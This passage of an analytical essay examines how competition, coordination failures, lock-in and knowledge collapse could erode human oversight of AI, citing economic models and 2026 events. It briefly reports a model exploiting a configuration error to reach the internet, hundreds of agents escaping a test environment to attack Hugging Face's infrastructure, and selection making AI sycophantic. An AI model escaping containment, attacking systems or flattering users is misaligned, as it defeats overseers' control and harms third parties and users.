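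Researchers have also begun to build the kind of models that Cowen asked for. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors. It supports Cowen's first point for the early stages, when people will still decide which systems receive computing power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI systems as two interacting populations to study when selection favours AI behaviour that benefits humans. In the model, mutual benefit is not enough for selection to favour such behaviour, and under some conditions selection never favours it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), AI agents competed to answer arithmetic problems in a market that rewarded either accuracy or using little text, and the two sets of rules produced agents with different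 traits. An arithmetic market is very different from a hospital, but the result fits Cowen's view that the outcome depends on what buyers reward.

Cowen has since called the selection pressures on AI models "relatively benign", in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). His main reservation is about armed forces, which will pay for models that are good at killing people. But armed forces also place extreme value on obedience, so he thinks the danger there comes from the people giving the orders.

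Even if Cowen is right, his objection does not address selection among institutions. It may also strengthen the case for passive loss of control, since people have less reason to check a well-behaved system. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive and sycophantic, so they are more likely to confirm their users' mistakes than to compete with them for power.

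### Do adopters gain an advantage?

The clearest evidence of a competitive advantage would be institutions with less human review growing faster or closing less often than similar institutions with more review. The evidence below is less direct because it is about profits and output after people adopt AI.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. The share whose organisations were using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% in a year. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, even though 80% said that AI had made them more productive. Some of the productivity gain may have gone to customers through lower prices, or to the employees themselves. About one in five respondents said that the cost of running AI had limited their use of it.

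These are respondents' own estimates, and people may misjudge how much of a company's profit comes from AI. The average may also hide a few organisations that gained a lot. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and described its effect as significant. Selection can work through a group this small. If firms with 6% of a market grew 30% a year faster than the rest, they would have half of it in about ten years. But the share of respondents reporting such gains has not risen either, so other organisations have apparently not yet learned to copy them.

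Tinkoff and colleagues also found that the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If large organisations outperform smaller ones over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether the agents helped or whether successful organisations could afford more of them.

Software should be one of the easier places to find an advantage, because programmers adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and reviewing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who used everything from automatic code completion to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, which are recorded changes to the code. But they worked on only 50% more projects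 and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified, single-stage version of their model shows what this implies. Let *A* be the amount of code that the AI supplies and *H* the amount of human effort, with both starting at 1 and having equal weight. Output is then

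*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%. But if *A* rises to 2.8 and the firm also doubles its human effort, output reaches about 2.3 times its original level.

Because human review limits output, a firm that found a safe way to do without it could gain a large advantage over its rivals. But until that happens, reviewers become more valuable as code becomes more plentiful, and competition should favour firms that have more of them or use them better. A firm that simply stopped reviewing would release more software, but also more faults.

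Releasing more software may not help a firm grow. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps in the three months after release. The new apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. The study could not measure quality directly and did not cover software that companies build for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

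*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) suggests a much smaller effect on output. It used a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The estimated rise in online code contributions was only 3.6%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 180%, which combines the effects of several generations of tools on the people who adopted them. But both studies found that AI wrote much of the code without a matching increase in finished work.

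So far, the evidence doesn't support Hendrycks's expectation that institutions that resist AI will quickly lose to those that embrace it. Adoption is spreading faster than measurable gains in profit, which suggests that institutions are often adopting AI because they are copying others or expect future gains. This could change if AI systems become reliable enough to take over reviewing as well as writing.

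### Where selection is weak

Competition has less influence over institutions that can survive despite performing worse than others. A monopoly is the standard example, but its protection from competition may not last. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by making it necessary for some websites and preventing users from removing it. People eventually left for better browsers, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. A water company whose customers have no other supply can survive poor performance for much longer.

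Courts are even better protected from competition. A criminal defendant can't choose a faster court, and a government won't close the only court in a district because its judges read every page. Competition is stronger in commercial disputes, where companies can often agree to use a private arbitrator instead. Public hospitals are in between, because a government may keep an unprofitable hospital open but give more money to one that treats more patients.

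Institutions that face little competition can still imitate each other. An administrator who copies a respected hospital has a good defence if the new system fails, which is the motive Alchian described. Public institutions could therefore adopt AI as quickly as private ones, but losses would put less pressure on them to abandon it if it doesn't work. But they can imitate caution just as easily. After a well-publicised failure, many hospitals might restore human review at once, including those where it wasn't needed.

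Licensed professions have a different kind of protection. If only a doctor may sign a prescription, a clinic without doctors can't enter the market, however little it charges. The law preserves doctors' formal authority, but their effective control also depends on how carefully they review what they sign. Suppose one doctor spends three minutes reading each prescription drafted by an AI and another spends ten seconds. Both doctors' signatures are valid, but the second doctor can see more patients, so her clinic can charge less. Competition will favour her unless an inspector, insurer or patient can tell the difference.

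## If everyone can see the problem, why do they not agree to stop?

If careful reading makes a clinic lose patients, all the clinics in a town could agree to keep reading carefully, so that none would lose patients to a less careful rival. But each clinic would do better if it secretly broke the agreement while the others kept it, so the agreement might not last.

Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms could each save $4 million by replacing their staff with AI. The workers are also customers of both firms, so each time a firm dismisses its staff, both firms lose $3 million in sales. If only one firm automates, it gains $1 million and the other loses $3 million. If both automate, each saves $4 million but loses $6 million in sales, so each is $2 million worse off than if neither had automated.

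Automating is still a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other firm does. If the rival keeps its staff, a firm that automates gains $1 million instead of nothing. If the rival automates, the firm loses $2 million instead of $3 million. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone has a dominant strategy but would be better off if nobody followed it. A promise to keep the staff doesn't help, because it changes none of these figures. Agreement is enough for drivers choosing a side of the road, because once they agree on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right.

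### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this dilemma with *N* identical firms, each of which chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of the AI. But the displaced worker has less to spend, which costs the industry *ℓ* in sales. The firms sell at the same price and divide the revenue equally, so the firm that automated the task keeps the whole saving but loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales. Each further task is also harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how fast the difficulty grows.

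A firm acting alone automates until the next task would cost as much to integrate as it would bring in, which gives a share of

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

Firms that chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit would count the whole loss, and would automate only

(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.30, so *s* = 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the loss in sales is *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. With *k* = 1, the results are as follows.

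| Firms in the industry | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, or all firms acting jointly | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Ten | 66.5% | 1.2% | 53% |
| Very many | approaches 70% | approaches 0 | approaches 51% |

When there are very many firms, each saves 49% of its wage bill but loses half of that saving to lower sales and spends the other half on integration. Workers lose almost half their income, and owners gain nothing.

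Competition makes the result worse here because each extra competitor reduces the share of the damage that a firm bears. A monopolist bears all of it and stops at 35%. More productive AI also widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. Each firm produces more in the hope of taking sales from its rivals, but when they all do so, no firm's market share grows.

### Why the model favours a tax

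If all ten firms in the example agreed to stop at 35%, each would gain 6.1% of its wage bill. A firm that broke the agreement and automated 66.5% of its tasks would raise its gain to 11.1%, while the other nine firms' gains would fall to 5.0%. An agreement among only some of the firms would also help only a little. If five of the ten acted together, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks, and the other five would stay at 66.5%.

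Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on each automated task completely removes the excess automation. The tax must equal the part of the loss that falls on other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). With ten firms, that is 0.315 per task, which cuts the saving from 0.70 to 0.385. Subtracting the firm's own share of the lost sales, 0.035, leaves 0.35, so each firm stops after automating 35% of its tasks.

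The other policies fail because they change a firm's gain from automating one more task too little or not at all. A universal basic income gives every firm more customers, no matter how much that firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever a firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares in their firm helps somewhat, because workers spend part of the profits on the industry's products, but much of the benefit goes to rival firms. Retraining reduces the loss itself, but some excess automation remains unless displaced workers recover all their lost income. Bargaining, the sixth policy, fails for the reasons above.

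This result depends heavily on assuming that displaced workers recover only part of their income. If they recovered all of it, there would be no excess automation to tax, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The model also assumes that firms can't make binding agreements or check how much their rivals automate. Firms choose only once, so they can't punish a rival later for breaking an agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that punishment would work badly anyway, because automation is costly to undo and cheating is hard to detect among many firms.

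A tax is the only one of the six policies that fully solves the problem, but in this model a law capping automation at 35% would have the same effect on identical firms. Either way, the firms need an outside authority that can bind all of them. Even then, automation might move to countries without the rule.

The model also misses part of what consumers gain when AI makes goods cheaper, because it measures welfare in money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for their effect to be easy to detect, and they describe the problem as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

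### From lost customers to lost judgment

*The AI Layoff Trap* is about jobs and consumer demand, not control. The firms it describes could automate far too much and still have effective control of every system they use. The paper mentions human oversight only briefly, citing Bastani and Cachon's work on the rising cost of keeping reviewers vigilant as another reason to automate.

To apply the model to control, we need a loss that spreads across institutions as lost sales do. The best candidate is a decline in the number of people who can do the work without AI. A clinic pays to train junior doctors to treat patients unaided, but many of them later work elsewhere. They give second opinions, testify in court and notice faults in systems that other clinics also use. When the clinic delegates a task to AI and stops training people to do it, other clinics and the courts also have fewer people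 who can step in. Here *ℓ* would be the expected cost of the resulting errors and interruptions.

The clinic's share of this loss may not be 1/*N*. If it bears a share *b*, it delegates (*s* − *bℓ*)/*k* of its tasks, and the excess is (1 − *b*)*ℓ*/*k*. A clinic that would have to close whenever its system failed might bear half the loss. It would then limit its delegation as much as a firm with one competitor, even in a town with 50 clinics. So the problem should be worst for skills that an institution rarely needs itself but that others rely on it to maintain.

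Some of the loss falls on patients, who are not players in the game. Even if every clinic in the country signed a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit, the clinics would still ignore any harm to patients that didn't affect profits through fees or lawsuits. In the layoff model, by contrast, the firms have a selfish reason to want the limit.

The logic is also weaker when the damage is hard to see. Everyone in the layoff model can see it, but a clinic may not know that its doctors have lost a skill. Part of the problem may therefore be ignorance, and better information would help with that, though it can't help with a prisoner's dilemma.

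Second, sales in the model fall by the same amount with each automated task, while the value of human judgment probably depends on how much of it is left. Losing one specialist hardly matters when there are a thousand, but it might when there are only three. As specialists become scarce, a clinic that still has some could charge a lot for their opinions, or pay less for insurance. A clinic's best choice would then depend on what the others did, and the decline might stop by itself. But if training a specialist takes ten years, a clinic has to anticipate the shortage long before it affects prices.

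The case for a tax does not fully apply here either. A tax on every AI task would discourage a clinic from automating its appointment reminders, even though doing so would not weaken anyone's medical judgment. Paying institutions to keep training people, perhaps from a levy on all of them, would address the loss more directly. The size of the payment would depend on *ℓ*, which is much harder to estimate for judgment than for sales.

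### A test on the AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI are a good test of whether rivals can restrain themselves, because there are few of them, their leaders discuss the danger in public, and they follow each other's work closely. Their main worry is active loss of control, so their example doesn't show how fast institutions lose skills. But their choice is similar to the one institutions face, because a developer keeps most of the commercial gain from moving faster while the risk falls on everyone.

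A decision Anthropic made in February 2026 fits the trap well. The company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition suggests that the company's best choice depended on where its rivals stood. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, its best choice would be the same regardless of its rivals, so an agreement between developers may be easier to maintain than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

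Later in the year, developers did slow down without any agreement. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause for models it intended to release. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run also remained on hold. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

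These pauses contradict the model only if they cost OpenAI more than they saved it. OpenAI had its own strong reasons to stop. In July, hundreds of its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another escape could have led to lawsuits and driven customers away. Even in the layoff model, firms hold back more when they bear more of the loss themselves.

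Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is better evidence against the trap. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller research projects continued, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes that Anthropic had announced two new models on 9 November. The delay shows that a developer can voluntarily give up some speed, but not that it would let itself fall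 behind its competitors.

Amodei attributes such restraint partly to a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint brings a firm some private benefit, which the layoff model leaves out. But his evidence is his own experience, and he concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, whose lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages rivals to compete on capabilities as well as responsible practices, which does more harm than good if even the most careful company isn't careful enough.

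### Calls for a binding limit

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

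A firm caught in the trap would also make these calls, so they don't show that the developers have escaped it. In the ten-firm example, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks when left to itself, yet would gain from a law that held everyone to 35%. Similarly, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones, while Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI has also asked for common standards, so that companies taking longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

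Developers that call for limits may also be acting out of self-interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford fixed compliance costs that small ones can't. A developer could sincerely want protection from the race and also welcome a rule that burdens its smaller rivals more. Whether it accepts limits that hurt it more than those rivals would be better evidence of its motives than what it writes.

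The voluntary commitments so far do not provide that evidence. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord has no deadlines or penalties, and argues that the signatories already had the controls it describes. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They let evaluators in but, according to thezvi, did not give them full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

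A binding private agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, restricts deals between competitors to limit output or slow innovation, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as such a deal. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow development, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

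Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials thought companies could already cooperate on safety within the law. They are probably right about sharing information on security flaws, for which the government issued guidance in 2014, but that guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their products.

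Their suspicion has some basis in the layoff model itself. The 35% rate maximises the firms' joint profit, which is also what a cartel would aim to do. Workers in the model also gain from the firms' restraint. If AI developers held back, the public might gain safety but would wait longer for useful products, and the companies can't be expected to weigh the two impartially. This favours a limit set by a legislature over one the companies negotiate among themselves.

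Between October and early December, the developers pressed harder for such a limit but did not get one. On 30 November, Amodei proposed letting the government block training or releases. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan's article reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

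OpenAI also took a small step towards making an agreement enforceable. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This is the same problem as in the layoff model, where choices can't be observed. OpenAI then promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures were commercially sensitive. If other developers did the same, each could check whether the rest were slowing down.

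Eleven weeks is too short to conclude that legislation will fail. The developers' record does suggest that organizations that all see a danger can pause for a few weeks, but that longer restraint needs a rule that also binds their competitors. There are far more hospitals and law firms than AI developers, and they would find it harder to watch each other. But they already answer to regulators and professional bodies that could require all of them to keep training people, so they would not need to create a new authority.

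## Why is adoption hard to reverse?

Suppose the professional bodies did act, and gave every clinic a year to become able to treat patients without its AI system. The clinic whose doctor now signs every draft unchanged would have to undo several changes, and some would take much longer to undo than others.

The contract is the easiest obstacle to remove. The clinic may owe the supplier fees for another three years, and its patient records may be in a format that only the supplier's software can read. The clinic can solve both problems with money, although doing so is expensive. It could have avoided most of the expense by insisting on a contract with a short notice period and a right to a usable copy of its records.

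A clinic that has organized its working day around an AI system will find it hard to go back. Suppose each doctor saw 20 patients a day before the system took over the drafting, and now sees 30. Without the system, the clinic would have to turn away a third of its patients or employ 50% more doctors. It would also have to hire a pharmacist to check prescriptions, because it abolished that post.

Skill takes even longer to restore. The older doctors may have lost some of theirs through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Researchers have looked for this effect in doctors who perform colonoscopies. The older doctors once prescribed unaided, so they could probably relearn how. The younger doctors have always worked from drafts and never learned to prescribe without them, a problem called never-skilling. They would need the training they missed, from someone who still has the skill.

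The people who set rules can also come to assume that doctors use the system. An insurer might base its fees on what a consultation costs with AI, or a court might treat a doctor who works without it as negligent. A single clinic can't change such rules, and they would bind it even if all its doctors were still excellent.

These obstacles reinforce one another. Puffert's *Path Dependence* lists three conditions that the economic historian Paul David thought could lock in a practice: its parts have to fit together, it works better the more people use it, and people have made investments in it that are hard to undo, including in skills. The clinic's short appointments depend on the drafts, and its staffing depends on the short appointments, so the clinic can't easily change one without the others.

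### A department that stops hiring

A hypothetical hospital department shows how long the staffing problem can last. The department has 20 specialists, and an AI system lets it do the same work with 44% fewer, or about 11. It dismisses nobody but stops hiring, and 10% of its remaining specialists retire or leave each year. It has about 16 specialists after two years, 13 after four and 11 after six.

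To go back, the department needs nine new specialists. If each takes five years to train, going back will take at least that long, even if all nine start on the same day.

Nine trainees would also be too few, because the specialists keep leaving. After five more years only six or seven of the 11 would remain, so the department would need 13 or 14 trainees to get back to 20. The 11 specialists would have to teach them all while treating patients.

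The hiring freeze could even leave the department too small to work *with* the AI. If the department also stops training people and takes on its next trainee in the sixth year, that trainee won't qualify until the eleventh, when only six specialists are left. To level off at 11 specialists, the department has to start training replacements about a year after it adopts the system. At that point it still has 18 specialists and looks badly overstaffed, so few managers would find the training easy to defend in a budget meeting.

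The department could recruit from other hospitals within months, unless they all adopted the same system in the same year. A slow return also matters much less if the department can keep using the AI while training people. The danger is losing the AI suddenly, perhaps because the supplier goes bankrupt or somebody discovers a serious fault, which would leave 11 specialists to do the work of 20.

A reserve would not be very expensive. If the department hired one qualified specialist a year instead of none, it would have 15 after six years, four more than it needed. But other hospitals would get some of the benefit of those four salaries, which is the problem a training levy would address.

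### How an early lead becomes permanent

The clinic might have been able to choose a system that was easier to leave. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) explains why a market may not settle on the best option. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning each adoption makes them more valuable to the next adopter. A supplier of medical AI that serves more hospitals can learn from more mistakes, and newly hired doctors are more likely to know its product already.

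In Arthur's basic model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. In Puffert's example, before anyone has adopted either technology, a customer's favourite is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 8. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, it is worth more even to customers who would otherwise prefer B, so every later customer chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

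Until then, the lead moves up or down at random, like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. On average, it takes 441 adoptions for one technology to get 21 ahead, and at the start each is equally likely to get there first. But if the first five customers all happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises to 62%, so those five could determine which technology thousands of later customers adopt. An observer who knew every customer's preference, but not the order in which customers would arrive, could not predict the winner.

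Arthur also considered a case where, unlike in that example, one technology is better for everyone. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. The first customer chooses A, which makes it even more attractive to the second, so nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next customer, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. B might be a system that asks the doctor for her judgment before offering its own. This is slower at first but gives the supplier better information to learn from.

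The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of B could profit by selling it below cost to the first customers and raising the price later. If nobody can gain by moving people to B, even after counting the cost of the move, then staying with A is the efficient choice, they argued. Puffert replies that people often can't know which technology will turn out better until it is too late. AI suppliers can also afford to subsidise early customers, but they profit from customers who can't leave, so they have little reason to subsidise the system that best preserves their customers' independence.

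The QWERTY keyboard, the most famous historical example, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, which encouraged offices to buy QWERTY machines and more typists to learn on them. He thought this shut out the Dvorak keyboard, which he considered superior. But Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that Dvorak was better. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call QWERTY's inefficiency a misconception.

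This undermines the claim that the market chose a bad keyboard, but not David's explanation of how it won, which Puffert says Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed. Railways are a better example. The engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Most engineers have since favoured a broader gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use his, because a new line is more useful if trains from neighbouring lines can run on it.

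Arthur's argument is about which competing technology comes to dominate, so it explains dependence on a particular supplier better than dependence on AI. A hospital might be able to change AI suppliers over a weekend and still be unable to work without one. Common data formats would make it easier to switch suppliers but wouldn't reduce the hospital's dependence on AI. However, human expertise also has increasing returns. A specialist is more useful when she has colleagues to consult and up-to-date research to read, and she loses some of that whenever others give up the work.

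### When shared knowledge shrinks

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a whole community could lose its expertise in this way. In the model, a good decision requires both shared knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without shared knowledge, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can't use even a perfect description of the symptoms.

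A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows, perhaps by describing the case to colleagues. She makes the effort for her patient. Her contribution to shared knowledge is an externality, too small for her to take into account but important when thousands of doctors contribute.

AI advice also gives the doctor information about the patient, so it replaces part of what her effort would have achieved. The model measures knowledge by its precision, the inverse of the variance of an estimate. At a precision of 1, the doctor has a 68% chance of judging the patient's condition accurately enough. If her effort adds another unit of precision, that chance rises to 84%. But if AI advice has already raised the precision to 4, the same effort raises her chance only from 95% to 97%, so she reasonably puts in less effort.

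Shared knowledge has the opposite effect, so effort helps most in a community that already knows a lot. If the doctor has only a 50% chance of understanding the disease, a 16-point gain in understanding the patient adds 8 points overall.

Let *K* be the precision of shared knowledge, *z* the effort each person makes, *n* how well the community pools what its members learn, and *v* how quickly the world changes. The next generation's shared knowledge, *K*′, is given by

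1/*K*′ = 1/(*K* + *nz*) + *v*

People's effort adds to shared knowledge, and changes in the world, such as a new disease, make some of it obsolete. If *K* starts at 1, *v* is 0.1 and everyone stops making an effort, shared knowledge halves in ten generations.

Knowledge is in a steady state, meaning it stays constant, when effort exactly replaces what becomes obsolete. In the basic model, zero knowledge is always a steady state, because nobody makes an effort when there is no shared knowledge to make it worthwhile. Whether a community slides towards zero depends on whether the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%, is above or below 4.

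Suppose that shared knowledge is scarce and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort only to half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge shrinks further.

Above an elasticity of 4, a community can have three steady states of knowledge: zero, a high level, and a threshold in between. A community that starts above the threshold ends up at the high level, and one that starts below it ends up at zero. More accurate AI raises the threshold and lowers the high level. At some accuracy the two meet and disappear, and every community then falls to zero, however much it knew at the start, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. A small improvement in AI can therefore have a very large effect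 on knowledge in the long run.

Below an elasticity of 4, there is no such trap and no sudden collapse, and a community with any shared knowledge will settle at a positive level. But more accurate AI still gradually lowers that level, towards zero as accuracy increases without limit.

This is also why better AI can make people worse off. Each improvement in accuracy helps today's decisions less than the one before, as the step from 95% to 97% suggests, while the loss of shared knowledge hurts more as that knowledge becomes scarce. Under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own cases, further improvement beyond a certain level of accuracy does more harm than good in the long run. That level is below the point of collapse, so a community might pass it without noticing anything dramatic.

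Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator limit the precision of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If shared knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first withhold the advice until people had rebuilt it, and then allow advice up to the limit. Doctors would have to give today's patients worse advice than they could, for the benefit of later patients. The paper's other remedy is to pool human knowledge more effectively. This always makes people better off in the model, but the protection grows slowly as more people's knowledge is pooled. For large communities, pooling knowledge among a million people rather than a thousand only about doubles the AI accuracy they can withstand.

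### Objections to the model

Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, the most important number in the model. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that collapse depends on it, and that doctors, lawyers and engineers have reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well. They could lose their licences or reputations if they stopped, and many enjoy the work. An elasticity above 4 is certainly high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of training, make effort less elastic. But institutions can change those standards, and a hospital that trusts its AI may be tempted to relax them.

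AI can also add to shared knowledge, as it did when AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicted protein structures for biologists everywhere to use. Only the basic version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing, which Kallel and El Louadi call the model's most vulnerable assumption. An extension adds a fixed amount of shared knowledge in each generation from synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort, so knowledge never falls to zero. More accurate advice still reduces knowledge in both the best and the worst steady state, because people make less effort.

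That answer is incomplete because it assumes that AI's contribution to shared knowledge stays fixed as its advice improves, when in practice the same advances may improve both. Kallel and El Louadi sketch a version in which AI's contribution grows with its accuracy, and shared knowledge can then increase. Acemoglu and colleagues examine one such benefit, that better AI also helps people pool what they know, and find that their conclusion holds only if this benefit doesn't grow too quickly. The answer probably differs by field. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so AI can add reliable knowledge by itself. Where checking is slow or expensive, as in much of medicine, the case for the pessimistic version is stronger.

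Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model has only two fixed types of knowledge. It includes the loss of old skills but leaves out new ones, such as judging when an AI's answer needs checking. This is a fair criticism of the welfare calculation. But the new skills are less reassuring about control, because someone whose skill lies in working with an AI may be of little use when the AI is switched off.

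In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins notes that the model also omits differences in age and motive. Real communities include older experts who teach and maintain standards for their own sake, much as grandmothers helped raise children in early human societies. AI advice doesn't weaken these experts' motives, so they would keep adding to shared knowledge after younger people stopped. Robbins observes that their contributions would have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data and remove the steady state at zero.

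Experienced specialists start out as novices, so a department that stops hiring eventually runs short of them. It might still have plenty in the sixth year but only a handful in the eleventh. Older experts can delay the decline for a working lifetime, which may be long enough to notice it and respond, but only if they have somebody to teach.

The available evidence shows at most parts of the mechanism. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Programmers who ask an AI in private leave nothing for others to read. But programmers may have moved their discussions elsewhere, and many of the lost questions may have been ones the site had already answered. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI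 Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted a different model to Wikipedia and found that contributions from AI rose while those from people fell. In their model, people also learn from AI answers, and the outcome can be healthy growth or decline, depending partly on how strictly a site screens AI contributions.

### How beginners learn

Much professional skill is tacit, meaning people can't fully write it down and have to learn it by working beside someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over the routine work that beginners do in exchange for this experience. In the model, output rises immediately, but later growth can slow, even if there are as many jobs for beginners as before.

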